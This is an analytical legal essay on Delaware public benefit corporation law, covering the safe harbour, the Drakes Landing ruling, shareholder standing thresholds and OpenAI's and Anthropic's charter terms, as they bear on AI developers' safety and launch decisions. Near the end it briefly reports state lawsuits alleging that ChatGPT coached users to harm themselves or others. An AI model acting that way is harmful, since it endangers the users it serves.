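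3. **Showing a breach.** The sentence in the minutes now helps the directors. It is evidence that they weighed the public's interests against shareholders' money, as section 365(a) requires. To get past the safe harbour, she needs facts suggesting that they were uninformed, had a personal stake or did something that no sensible person would approve. The delay cost 2.5 per cent of a year's revenue, and the company got three months of test results for it. She has no such facts.

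4. **Getting a remedy.** Suppose that the directors had barely glanced at the test reports, and so lost the safe harbour. She still could not get damages, for the reasons that made it hard to avoid asking the board. At the ordinary corporation, the sentence in the minutes would have left her an argument for bad faith and therefore for damages. Here she could only ask for a court order, and the three months would almost certainly be over before she got one.

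The PBC directors are in an easier position because of both the statute and their candid minutes. If they had recorded a good business reason instead, they would probably have won under either corporate form.

The directors could lose this protection if one of them owned a large part of a rival that gained from the delay, or if they had voted without asking for any test results. They could also lose it if they extended the delay year after year with no plan to earn anything from the company's models, because at some point they would no longer be pursuing shareholders' interests at all. Nobody knows where a court would put that point, but a three-month delay is surely far short of it.

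### The same board launches on time

Suppose instead that the directors read the safety team's report, question the team, and vote to launch on schedule against its advice. According to the minutes, they decided that $1.5 billion in revenue and the benefits to users outweighed the remaining risk. A shareholder with a large enough stake thinks the decision was reckless and sues them for failing to balance competing interests.

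The suit fails because the directors have the same defence as before. They were informed, because the condition requires them only to consider the safety team's advice, not to follow it. They were disinterested, even if the launch raised the value of their shares, because under section 365(c) owning shares is not enough to create a conflict. And many people of sound judgment would release a profitable product on time. If the model then causes the accident that the safety team feared, the victims cannot sue the directors under section 365 either.

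Dorff and Whitmer (2025) write in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that "Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose," even if a nonprofit chose the directors. Both had signed an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring plan, so they were not neutral, but the wording of section 365 supports them because it sets no stricter test for a board that chooses profit over purpose.

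The rule on shares in section 365(c) probably helps a board that launches more than one that waits. Directors' shares will usually give them a reason to launch. For example, a director with $100 million of stock gains $1 million if a launch raises the share price by 1 per cent. Under the rule, a critic cannot rely on that financial interest alone to show a conflict of interest.

An ordinary board can safely record that it considered only revenue. A PBC board that did so would be admitting that it had not done the balancing the statute requires, and it might lose the safe harbour because it had not informed itself about the other two interests. This would still be much less dangerous than the ordinary board's admission about the lost $1.5 billion. If the PBC directors had no conflict of interest and were protected by an exculpation clause, they would not owe damages. A court could perhaps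 order them to reconsider the launch, but they could then discuss it properly and reach the same decision.

Defenders of the form can fairly reply that a duty to weigh interests affects how a board works, even if it does not determine the result. Gibson Dunn advises PBC boards to keep a record, made at the time, showing that they informed themselves about all three interests, considered them and balanced them. No court has required separate minutes on each, but the firm expects such a record to make the safe harbour easier to use. To produce one for a launch, somebody has to bring the safety team's findings to the directors. A director with doubts can also insist that the law requires the board to discuss those findings, which is easier than pressing a personal worry on impatient colleagues. Alexander's guidebook adds guidance on setting up a committee and a rubric for making decisions.

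PBCs must also report to their shareholders at least every two years. The Delaware Code requires the report to give the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. A board that had overruled its safety team three times since the last report would at least have to consider how to describe its record.

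The report might not have to mention the three votes, though. The board chooses the objectives and the standards, and could measure the company's success by how many researchers use its models. The company does not have to publish the report or, as Delaware Lawyer notes, have an outsider certify its performance.

Gibson Dunn's advice is about how to win a lawsuit and is not evidence that PBC boards decide differently from other boards. The duty to weigh competing interests probably matters most when directors are undecided and would not otherwise have heard from the safety team. A board that already wants to launch can satisfy the duty with an hour of serious discussion and a careful page of minutes.

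## The first court ruling on the protection: Drakes Landing, July 2026

Delaware had offered the PBC form for nearly thirteen years before one of its courts had to decide what PBC directors owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. On 29 July 2026, Vice Chancellor Cook of the Court of Chancery dismissed *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, a case about a student lender, without a trial. Richards Layton's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) describes the ruling as the first written decision to address the question squarely.

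### A lender short of cash

MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Its agreements with its own lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on 31 January 2025, and it did not have the money. In October 2024 it had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the effort failed.

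Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, first offered MPower a $15 million loan. They already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5 per cent of its shares, and Tilden Park had chosen two members of MPower's board. On 30 January, a day before the deadline, the funds raised the loan to $20 million and added an option to swap that debt for new shares at $2.04 each, later $2.25. Investors in MPower's last funding round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. The swap would give the funds nearly 85 per cent of the company and cut everyone else's combined holding from 74.5 per cent to 15 per cent.

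The board approved the terms the next day but kept the right to look for a better deal. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a committee of three independent directors, which hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. The committee told the adviser to look for a deal that would raise as much money with much less dilution.

MPower's lawyer and its chief executive recommended a shareholder vote, and owners of more than half the shares wrote to demand one. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a vote. By then the loan had grown to about $28 million. A separate agreement let the funds appoint seven directors and veto new debt, mergers and the hiring of managers.

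Shareholders with nearly 30 per cent of the stock sued in August 2025. They accused the three committee members of breaching their fiduciary duties by not searching hard enough for a better deal. According to the complaint, the adviser had not approached likely investors such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, and had turned away a group of existing shareholders who offered $20 million. The plaintiffs also sued the two funds for aiding and abetting the breach. They made the usual argument that directors had given up control for too little, and did not claim that the committee had accepted a worse price for the students' sake.

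### Why the Revlon rule did not apply

The plaintiffs relied on Revlon, which requires directors selling control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price reasonably available. Cook first had to work out whether Revlon is a standard of conduct, meaning a duty to get the best price, or a standard of review, meaning a closer look by the court at how the directors behaved. Delaware judges have treated it as each at different times, and he found the earlier decisions "less than clear".

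Cook held that Revlon cannot apply to a PBC as a standard of conduct. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance three interests, so a court cannot order them to pursue only one. Even the plaintiffs accepted that the rule might need modifying. Cook cited a 2014 article in which Leo Strine predicted this result.

Frederick Alexander and his co-authors had been less sure, in another 2014 article that Cook cites. They thought that courts might defer to directors on how to divide a deal's value between shareholders and the public, but still check that the directors had obtained as much total value as they reasonably could. Under that approach, a PBC board could accept $90 billion from a careful buyer instead of $100 billion from a reckless one. But the board might still fail that check if the careful buyer would have paid $95 billion and the board had not asked for more.

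Cook did not rule out something similar. Delaware courts review directors' decisions at three levels of strictness. The business judgment rule is the most lenient, and "entire fairness", under which a court examines both the price and the process, is the strictest. Between them is enhanced scrutiny, which courts normally apply to sales of control. A judge asks whether the directors pursued a reasonable aim by reasonable means. Courts take this extra care because a sale can distort the judgment of even honest directors, who may lose their positions or hope for new ones from the buyer.

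That danger is no smaller in a PBC, so Cook suggested that courts might apply "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing was within the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether they should, because the safe harbour was enough to dispose of the case. He added that the complaint would almost certainly have failed under enhanced scrutiny too.

The open question could matter a great deal to an AI developer. A judge applying enhanced scrutiny might ask whether it was reasonable to give up $10 billion for a promise to keep a safety team, if the buyer could break the promise a year later. A judge who asked only whether any sensible person would approve the decision would be unlikely to examine that.

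### How the safe harbour ended the case

The safe harbour has three conditions, and to get past it the plaintiffs had to allege facts suggesting that the committee had failed one of them. They conceded that the members were disinterested, and they could not plausibly call the deal a waste because MPower had received money it urgently needed.

The remaining question was whether the committee was informed. Cook did not decide how strict this test should be when control changes hands. The plaintiffs admitted that they could not show gross negligence, the standard under the business judgment rule. Under enhanced scrutiny, they would have to show that the directors' efforts to inform themselves were unreasonable. Their complaint failed this test too because it criticised only the search for a better price. Cook reasoned that PBC directors must inform themselves about three interests, and the complaint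 did not address the other two.

The plaintiffs argued in a later brief that the committee had not balanced anything, since the record contained no sign that it had. Cook rejected this because the argument was not in their complaint and they had no facts to support it. They had a right to inspect the company's records before suing but had not used it.

The committee therefore won without having to show that it had considered the students at all. Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarises the law as saying that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. Cook relied on that duty to free the committee from Revlon, but he did not have to decide whether the committee had performed it. This is an excellent result for a founder with a protective motive, but it should worry a founder with a binding one.

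A later court could weaken the duty further by reading one passage literally. Cook wrote that plaintiffs must allege a failure to become informed "as to the three interests". If that means plaintiffs must allege a failure on all three, directors who studied the revenue forecasts but never opened the safety report would count as informed, because they had considered shareholders' financial interests. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) takes the narrower view that a complaint attacking only the price may not be enough. That is probably the better reading, since the statute requires directors to consider each interest, but a board that had ignored its safety team would still cite the passage in its defense.

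The claim against the two funds failed too. Aiding and abetting requires a breach by somebody else, and under the safe harbour there was none. An exculpation clause would have left the breach in place, so people who helped might still have had to pay. (The plaintiffs had also asked for a court order against MPower and the committee, but they dropped that claim at the hearing.)

This part of the ruling could help a careful buyer of an AI developer. Shareholders who resented the $90 billion deal might sue the buyer as well as the directors, because the buyer has far more money. If the directors qualify for the safe harbour, a claim that the buyer aided their breach also fails. Gibson Dunn cautions that the buyer could still be liable for its own wrongdoing.

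### Would an ordinary board have won too?

Cook said he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim against the committee on two other grounds as well: MPower's exculpation clause and section 144 of the corporation law. Delaware rewrote section 144 in March 2025, and it covers ordinary corporations as well as PBCs. Richards Layton reads him as suggesting that the committee would have won even if MPower had not been a PBC.

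Greco and Guarnera (2026) argue in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that section 144 may now protect sales of control at ordinary corporations that would once have faced enhanced scrutiny, if disinterested directors approve the sale in good faith and without gross negligence. If they are right, PBC status gives a board less extra protection in a sale than one would think from the headlines about Revlon.

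MPower's committee probably did not need PBC status to win, but a board that accepts a lower bid for safety reasons would. Section 144 requires good faith towards shareholders, so it should not protect directors of an ordinary corporation who accept $90 billion because they fear what the $100 billion bidder would do with the models.

### Refusing a rich offer

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley whom Ortutay interviewed about Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, illustrates the value of PBC status with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. In Gadinis's view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth. He said a public benefit charter is meant to prevent that situation.

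Gadinis's argument omits that an ordinary board may refuse a bid it honestly considers too low. The advisers' estimate would have made that hard for Twitter's directors to claim, so their only reason to refuse would have been their distrust of the buyer.

Suppose an AI developer with PBC status is offered $150 a share for stock its advisers value at $100. The buyer has a record of releasing models that its own engineers considered unsafe. The directors commission a report on the buyer, ask what it plans to do with the company's models and consider how much shareholders stand to gain. They then refuse, and write in the minutes that the danger to the public outweighs a 50 per cent profit for shareholders. After Drakes Landing, a shareholder cannot argue that the directors had to treat the price as decisive. If no director has a personal stake, the safe harbour should cover the decision. The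 company has not wasted anything, because it still owns its business.

The example goes a little beyond the ruling, because MPower's committee accepted a deal and Cook did not consider a board that refused one. The case would be harder if the buyer offered to buy shares directly from shareholders. To stop that offer, the directors might need a poison pill like the one craigslist adopted. Cook quotes an earlier opinion under which enhanced scrutiny applies when directors intrude on shareholders' own rights, and preventing shareholders from selling their shares is an obvious example. A court might therefore examine a PBC's pill much more closely than a simple refusal.

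Some closer examination of directors' reasons would be healthy, because they can have bad ones for turning down an offer. A chief executive who expects the buyer to dismiss her may say she opposes the sale for the good of humanity. The safe harbour does not protect a director with a personal stake, but a shareholder might struggle to prove that she was trying to keep her job. With a public benefit as broad as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, a board could find a plausible objection to almost any buyer.

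The same discretion would protect a board that recorded its worries about the buyer and took the $150 anyway.

Companies considering the form now have a court ruling to guide them as well as the statute. Etsy, the online marketplace, gave legal uncertainty as one of its reasons for not becoming a PBC in 2017, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). Anthropic told investors before its listing that the law protects its directors when they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. It also warned that they might not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favour. Drakes Landing supports both statements, though neither was at issue in the case.

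### How far the ruling reaches

No court has yet ruled on a PBC's decision to hold back a product, but a board that delayed a launch should be in a stronger position than MPower's committee. The safe harbour covers any decision that involves the balancing duty. Delaying a model does not transfer control of the company, so a court would have no obvious reason to apply enhanced scrutiny.

The case is weaker support for directors who openly sacrifice shareholders' money. Nothing in the opinion suggests that MPower's committee did this, and the plaintiffs did not allege it. If directors admitted that a delay would cost shareholders $1.5 billion, a shareholder suing over it would raise arguments that Cook did not have to consider, such as whether a board can give shareholders' interests so little weight that it is no longer balancing them against other interests.

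Gibson Dunn warns lawyers not to read too much into the decision, mainly because the plaintiffs conceded so much. Other shareholders might inspect the minutes before suing and find that the directors had never discussed the public benefit. They could then include that allegation in their complaint, whereas these plaintiffs made it too late.

The safe harbour also excludes directors with a conflict of interest. Tilden Park's two directors stayed out of the vote. Cook noted that a director is not conflicted merely because a party to the deal appointed him, but a job at the fund or a financial interest in it could create a conflict. In May 2026 the same court largely refused to dismiss a suit over another dilutive financing, in Guilbeau v. Footprint. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) concludes that investment funds risk liability when directors they appointed approve deals that benefit the funds.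 An AI developer that needed rescue money would be wise to keep directors who work for the rescuer out of the decision.

Section 365(b) protects only directors, but a controlling shareholder may owe duties of its own. Gibson Dunn notes that the court did not consider whether Tilden Park and King Street together controlled MPower. The issue could arise at OpenAI, where the nonprofit foundation controls the PBC. A shareholder there might sue the foundation over its own conduct even if the PBC's directors had met every condition of the safe harbour.

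This is one trial judge's decision. The Delaware Supreme Court could overrule it, and another Court of Chancery judge could disagree with it. There is no sign of an appeal so far. Greco and Guarnera, writing four weeks after the ruling, do not mention one, and neither does Sidley in September. Delaware Courts' *All Courts Opinions and Orders* lists nothing on the case between 2 and 9 November 2026, but an appeal could still be pending.

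## Who can sue when directors neglect safety

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders in a PBC sue over the balancing duty only if they own at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough, even if that is less than 2 per cent. The shareholders who sued MPower's directors owned nearly 30 per cent of the company, but most shareholders in a PBC own far less. Customers, employees and members of the public cannot sue over the balancing duty, because directors owe them no duty under the PBC law.

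### How the threshold works

Under the Delaware Code, shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the minimum, which they must meet on the day they file the suit. For a listed company worth more than $100 million, the minimum is $2 million of shares, because that is less than 2 per cent of the company. The usual conditions for derivative suits also apply, so the shareholders must have held stock when the directors made the decision, and someone who first buys shares after a launch cannot sue over it.

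Before 2020, shareholders without the minimum stake might still have been able to sue. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) provided that shareholders with enough stock "may maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce the balancing duty, but it did not mention suits that shareholders bring over harm to themselves. Alexander saw another possible gap where an ordinary corporation owned a PBC and one of the parent's shareholders sued over the subsidiary, though he thought such a claim might be largely impracticable. The 2020 act seems to have closed both gaps by barring anyone without the minimum stake from bringing "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the duty.

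### Anthropic before and after its listing

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, in May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). At that valuation, the two per cent threshold was about $19.3 billion, though this is only a rough guide because the threshold is based on the number of shares, not their value. Amazon and Google could each have met it alone, since The Tech Portal puts each of their stakes at more than $100 billion at the later offer price. Almost all other shareholders would have had to combine their holdings with others' to reach it.

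Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and opened at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The higher price cut the number needed for a $2 million stake to about 17,900.

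Without Delaware's dollar alternative, a shareholder would have needed roughly 265 million shares to sue. At the offer price, those would be worth about $22 billion, or 11,000 times the dollar threshold. Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has only about 245 million shares, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express, and that total includes some stock options and some shares that he can only vote.

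Listing therefore made Anthropic's directors much easier to sue, perhaps even over earlier decisions. The Delaware Code measures the stake on the day of filing, so an investor who already held stock when Anthropic launched a model last summer could apparently challenge that launch now with $2 million in shares. Last summer she would have needed about $19 billion in shares. OpenAI does not plan to list until next year, so its shareholders still need the full 2 per cent.

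Two million dollars is still far more than most small investors have. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). An investor with $10,000 of stock would need 199 others with the same amount to sue. A campaign group might be able to organise that.

A fall in the share price can also disqualify a shareholder. For example, 30,000 shares are worth $2.49 million at $83 each. If a model then causes an accident that halves the price, the shares will be worth less than $1.25 million, and their owner can no longer sue alone over the decision that led to the accident.

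The threshold excludes even the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. According to Financial Express, the trust owns a single special share with no economic rights. One share out of some 13 billion is far below 2 per cent, and a share with no claim on the company's money is unlikely to have a market value of $2 million. The trustees could replace directors who neglected safety, which is a stronger power than suing them, but they could not ask a court to enforce the balancing duty.

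### Small shareholders who want less safety

The threshold also protects a cautious board, because it applies to complaints that directors gave too little weight to shareholders' money when balancing interests. An investor with $50,000 of Anthropic stock cannot sue on the ground that the directors struck the wrong balance by choosing a three-month delay that he thinks wasted his money.

The investor could try to avoid the threshold by presenting his complaint as a different kind of claim. If a director who voted for the delay owned part of a rival, he could accuse her of ordinary disloyalty. That claim does not depend on the balancing duty, so the threshold should not apply. A claim that the board was careless is harder to classify, because a board that failed to inform itself may have breached both the ordinary duty of care and the balancing duty. A judge would have to decide which breach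 the investor was really complaining about, and there is little sign that any court has had to do so yet.

The ownership threshold for suing is most useful to a founder who wants protection from shareholder suits while the company is private. Until November, hardly any of Anthropic's investors could have sued alone over a safety delay. A hedge fund can now buy $2 million of stock, wait for a delay it dislikes and sue. The safe harbour should defeat the suit, but the directors would still have to answer it.

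### Who would sue for more safety

Anthropic's largest investors have little reason to sue for more safety. When Anthropic listed, it also sold $26 billion of stock privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Most of these companies make or design chips and profit when AI developers buy more computing power. Alphabet might welcome a court order that delayed Claude, but only because its subsidiary Google sells a competing model.

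*The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) argues that pension funds and other institutions are also unlikely to sue. They have duties to their own investors, and a suit that moved a company's money from profit to public benefit would be hard to explain to them. This argument is persuasive for a company where a plaintiff needs 2 per cent of the shares, but less so for Anthropic, where $2 million of shares is enough and a wealthy individual could qualify.

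McRitchie's argument against Meta suggests that big funds should want more safety, because they own shares in nearly every company. A fund that owns banks, hospitals and airlines as well as Anthropic could lose far more from an AI accident than it would gain from an early launch. Laster rejected that argument for an ordinary corporation, but PBC directors have to weigh the interests of people the company affects, so a fund could raise the argument in a suit against them.

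Even so, a fund that sued would bear the whole cost while every other diversified investor shared the benefit. It would also be cheaper for the fund to talk to the company privately or, if it were free to, sell its shares.

The most plausible plaintiff may be an employee. At a company worth over $1 trillion, some safety researchers probably own 25,000 shares, and they are more likely than outside investors to know what the board heard before a launch. A researcher who sued would risk her job and accuse the company in which she held much of her wealth. She would also need to own shares already, because an option to buy them later is unlikely to count.

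A nonprofit worried about AI could buy $2 million of stock before any dispute arose. It would still own the shares afterwards, so the stake might cost it little unless the price fell. The ownership threshold is therefore a smaller obstacle for a well-funded group than the safe harbour.

### What a court could order

If the directors had no conflict of interest and the company's charter had an exculpation clause, the plaintiff could get only a court order, not damages. A judge could perhaps order directors who had ignored safety to consider it, but could not decide that a model needed three more months of testing.

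Such an order would have to come quickly. Suppose a shareholder learns ten days before a launch that the board never discussed the safety team's warning. In those ten days she must find enough other shareholders, get past the rule on asking the board first, and persuade a judge to stop the launch before hearing the full case. After the launch, the company can still withdraw the model if it runs only on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

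Money is a further obstacle, because a lawyer who expected to be paid out of the damages would have no reason to take the case. A determined plaintiff might still sue for publicity or to obtain documents showing how the board decided.

A small shareholder may be able to get some of those documents without suing over the balancing duty. Section 367 restricts such suits but does not mention requests to inspect company records. She could therefore ask for the minutes of the meeting, though she would have to satisfy the ordinary inspection rules, which Delaware tightened in 2025. If the minutes showed that the directors had never mentioned safety, she could show them to shareholders with larger stakes.

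### Reports to shareholders

Without such a request, shareholders depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Section 366 requires a benefit report only once every two years. An AI developer can release several models in that time, so a shareholder might read about a neglected warning about one model long after the developer has replaced it.

A company's charter, or its bylaws (internal rules subordinate to the charter), can require more frequent reports, publication, an outside standard or outside certification. The law lets a company send the report only to its shareholders, but Anthropic would struggle to keep it secret, because a reporter who owned one share would be entitled to a copy and would probably publish it online quickly.

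Many other states have stricter reporting rules, based on a model statute that B Lab drafted. The model requires a company to post a report on its website every year and to assess itself against a third party's standard, according to the legal guide *Benefit Corporations*. Rhode Island's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Preparation of annual benefit report*, also requires the company to describe any circumstances that hindered it in creating a public benefit. An AI developer under that law might have to disclose that competition had shortened its safety tests.

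A company can use a third party's standard without being audited. B Lab's standard, for example, is free, and nobody has to check the company's answers.

Many benefit corporations ignore their states' reporting requirements. Fisch and Solomon cite an early study by J. Haskell Murray in which only 8 to 10 per cent complied. Eric Franklin Amarante found that only one of Nevada's 697 benefit corporations had posted the required report on its website. Later research found higher rates in some places, but most were well below 20 per cent. A listed AI developer would probably do better, because it has a large legal department and journalists would notice a missing report. Still, the figures suggest that a duty to publish achieves little if nobody enforces it.

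### Suits under the model statute

The model statute creates a lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. According to the *B Lab Statutory Model*, this is the only way to sue over a company's failure to "pursue or create" the public benefit, or over a breach of the duties the statute imposes. The company does not have to pay damages if it loses.

Because of the word "create", shareholders can argue, as they cannot in Delaware, that the company did not produce the benefit, even if the directors thought hard about it. The benefit is also broader than in Delaware. In the version published by the Illinois General Assembly, a company must have a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole. Alexander notes that the model, unlike Delaware's law, specifically allows challenges to the substance of decisions that affect outsiders. A plaintiff could therefore argue that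 an AI developer had done more harm than good, which a Delaware judge would not consider.

But fewer shareholders may be able to make that argument. Fisch and Solomon report that some states reserve these proceedings for shareholders who hold at least 5 per cent, and quote Connecticut's law as an example. Five per cent of a company worth $1.1 trillion is $55 billion. For a very large listed company, Delaware's $2 million threshold lets far more shareholders sue, though their claim is weaker.

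### Has anyone enforced the balance?

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a suit by shareholders who wanted a PBC to do more for the public. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) describes Drakes Landing as the court's first PBC decision, and the plaintiffs in that case wanted a better price. Shareholders may have filed such suits and then settled or dropped them. Few PBCs were publicly listed during those years, and at a private one a plaintiff needed 2 per cent of the shares to sue.

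Leo Strine was hopeful about the public benefit corporation (PBC) when the form was new. Strine (2014) wrote in *Making It Easier for Directors To "Do The Right Thing"* that the Delaware law would impose on managers "an enforceable duty" to consider people other than shareholders. But he saw that enforcement depended on shareholders, and therefore on whether socially responsible funds would vote for their long-term principles "instead of cashing in for short-term gains". He also thought the form still had to pass what he called the "going public" test. With Anthropic's listing, that test now applies to a much larger company than any PBC that had listed before.

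Fisch and Solomon, who are more pessimistic, find that shareholders have almost the same powers in a PBC as in an ordinary corporation. A PBC's commitment to the public is therefore only as strong as its shareholders' willingness to put social value alongside or above profit. They also argue that the ownership threshold makes PBC directors harder to hold accountable than directors of ordinary corporations.

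Fisch and Solomon read the charters of fourteen Delaware PBCs: the four that were listed at the time and the ten largest with venture capital. Most of the stated purposes were too vague to enforce. Lemonade, an insurer, wants to be "the world's most loved insurance company", and Vital Farms, a food producer, aims to bring joy to its customers. They found only one purpose that anyone could measure objectively, MPower's "Lending to Students of Low-Income Backgrounds".

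Fisch and Solomon recommend clearer purposes, which would make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that directors had abandoned one. But a clear purpose helps only if a shareholder with enough stock to sue cares about it, and MPower's shareholders sued over the price. Fisch and Solomon also recommend making it easier for shareholders to sue, which would address that problem more directly.

Their two cautionary tales are weaker evidence. Etsy cut jobs and gave up its B Corp certificate under pressure from investors, and Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, sold itself to the consumer goods group Unilever. Neither was a PBC when this happened, so the cases show what investors can do to a company with a social mission without showing whether the PBC form would have prevented it. (Ben & Jerry's adopted the form later.)

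Letting everyone sue would expose directors to conflicting claims. A patient who wants a new drug sooner could sue the board for delaying a launch, while a hospital that fears a cyberattack could sue it for going ahead with the same launch. Directors facing both claims would have less freedom than directors of an ordinary corporation, and founders who wanted protection would avoid public benefit corporation status. Delaware could have had a public official enforce directors' duties, as it does for nonprofits, but it left enforcement to shareholders.

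### How outsiders sue instead

People outside an AI company can still sue the company itself under other laws. In November 2026 four nonprofits (the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the nonprofits allege that the companies knowingly built technology that they cannot reliably control and that could be catastrophic for humanity. They also object that the companies are handing AI research over to AI.

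The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or enjoyment of the general public, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Because the suit does not rest on the balancing duty, they could sue Google and Meta, which are ordinary corporations, alongside the two PBCs, and they did not need to own any shares.

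They are also asking for much more than a shareholder could hope to get under section 365. They want the court to bar the companies from developing their most advanced models further. To win, they will have to persuade a judge that past incidents and the danger of future ones justify such an order against a whole industry, which looks difficult. The case is too new to have tested any of these arguments.

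State governments have brought similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and in September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

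The safe harbour gives the companies no defence to these suits, because it protects directors only against claims that they breached their duties to the company and its shareholders. Candour may hurt the companies, since the nonprofits quote AI executives' warnings as evidence that the companies knew the danger. Candid minutes that protect a PBC's directors from its shareholders could equally help people later harmed by the company's model to sue.

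## Charter terms that turn permission into obligation

Section 365 leaves the choice between safety and profit to the board, so a founder who wants to bind directors has to add terms to the PBC's charter. OpenAI has added terms that limit the reasons its directors may act on when they decide about safety, and Anthropic has added a share structure that determines who becomes a director.

Four questions help to show how binding such a term is.

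1. Is the priority fixed? Directors who only have to consider safety can consider it and then decide against it. They have much less choice if safety must come before revenue.
2. Who can enforce the term? It needs someone who has the legal power to act and a reason to use it.
3. What remedy follows? An order that stops a launch is worth far more than a judgment two years later.
4. Who can waive it? If the directors can drop the term themselves, it binds them only for as long as they like.

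The cash requirement that got MPower into trouble passes all four tests. It applied regardless of what else the directors wanted to do with the money. The lenders could enforce it, and lenders in that position can usually either demand early repayment or agree to wait. MPower's directors took it seriously enough to accept a deal that could hand over control of the company.

PBC status alone does badly on every test. Directors can weight the three interests as they like, and the few shareholders who can sue will usually get, at best, an order to reconsider. The board and shareholders can agree to rewrite the public benefit or give up PBC status, and the public has no vote.

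### The reasons OpenAI's directors may not consider

OpenAI's charter requires directors of the PBC to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed in October 2025, they may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, made the same term a condition of her statement of no objection, which she issued a day later after a review of more than a year. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she wanted to stop shareholders' financial interests from diluting the nonprofit's public safety mission.

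The directors in the earlier example who launched on time recorded that revenue and the benefits to users outweighed the remaining risk. That record would help them at a PBC without the term, but at OpenAI it would be evidence against them because they counted revenue in a decision about safety.

OpenAI's directors could still launch the model if they gave different reasons, because the mission is broad enough to justify an early launch as well as a delay. They could even argue that making money serves the mission, since OpenAI needs revenue to pay for computers and would have little influence over how anyone builds AGI without them. A judge would find it hard to tell this argument from ordinary concern for shareholders.

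The term gives primacy to the mission, although Jennings said that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". The mission in the PBC's charter, as CNA quotes it, mentions research but not safety. Critics also noticed that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor interviewed in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), doubts that the change matters much, because the attorneys general still require the nonprofit to attend to safety. He is right that their conditions do more for safety than one word could. But directors who may consider only the mission have to take its wording seriously, and a mission to build AGI safely would have made an early launch harder to justify.

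The scope of the term is also unclear. It covers everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee decides, but OpenAI has not said publicly what else it counts as a safety or security issue. A decision to cut the safety team's budget may or may not count. Lobbying against a safety law probably doesn't, and Not For Private Gain regretted that the attorneys general had not explicitly extended the term to such lobbying.

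A shareholder who lost money through a delay might challenge the charter term. Section 365(a) requires a PBC's board to balance three interests, while OpenAI's charter forbids its board to balance them on safety issues. The memorandum ties the term to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter limit the board's powers. The shareholder could argue that a charter cannot remove a duty the legislature made mandatory, and no Delaware court appears to have settled the point. Directors who had followed their charter would have a good defence, but they might not be able to rely on the safe harbour, because it protects decisions that involve balancing.

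### Who can hold OpenAI to the term

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can act faster than anyone else. Under the memorandum, it can require safety measures or halt a model's release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety and security actions. Unlike a shareholder, the committee can act without holding a minimum stake, going to court, or showing that anyone breached a duty. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

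The nonprofit also appoints all the PBC's directors and can remove any of them. Shareholders can dismiss directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In November 2025 the nonprofit owned 26 per cent of the shares, so if it opposed a dismissal, the owners of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have had to support it.

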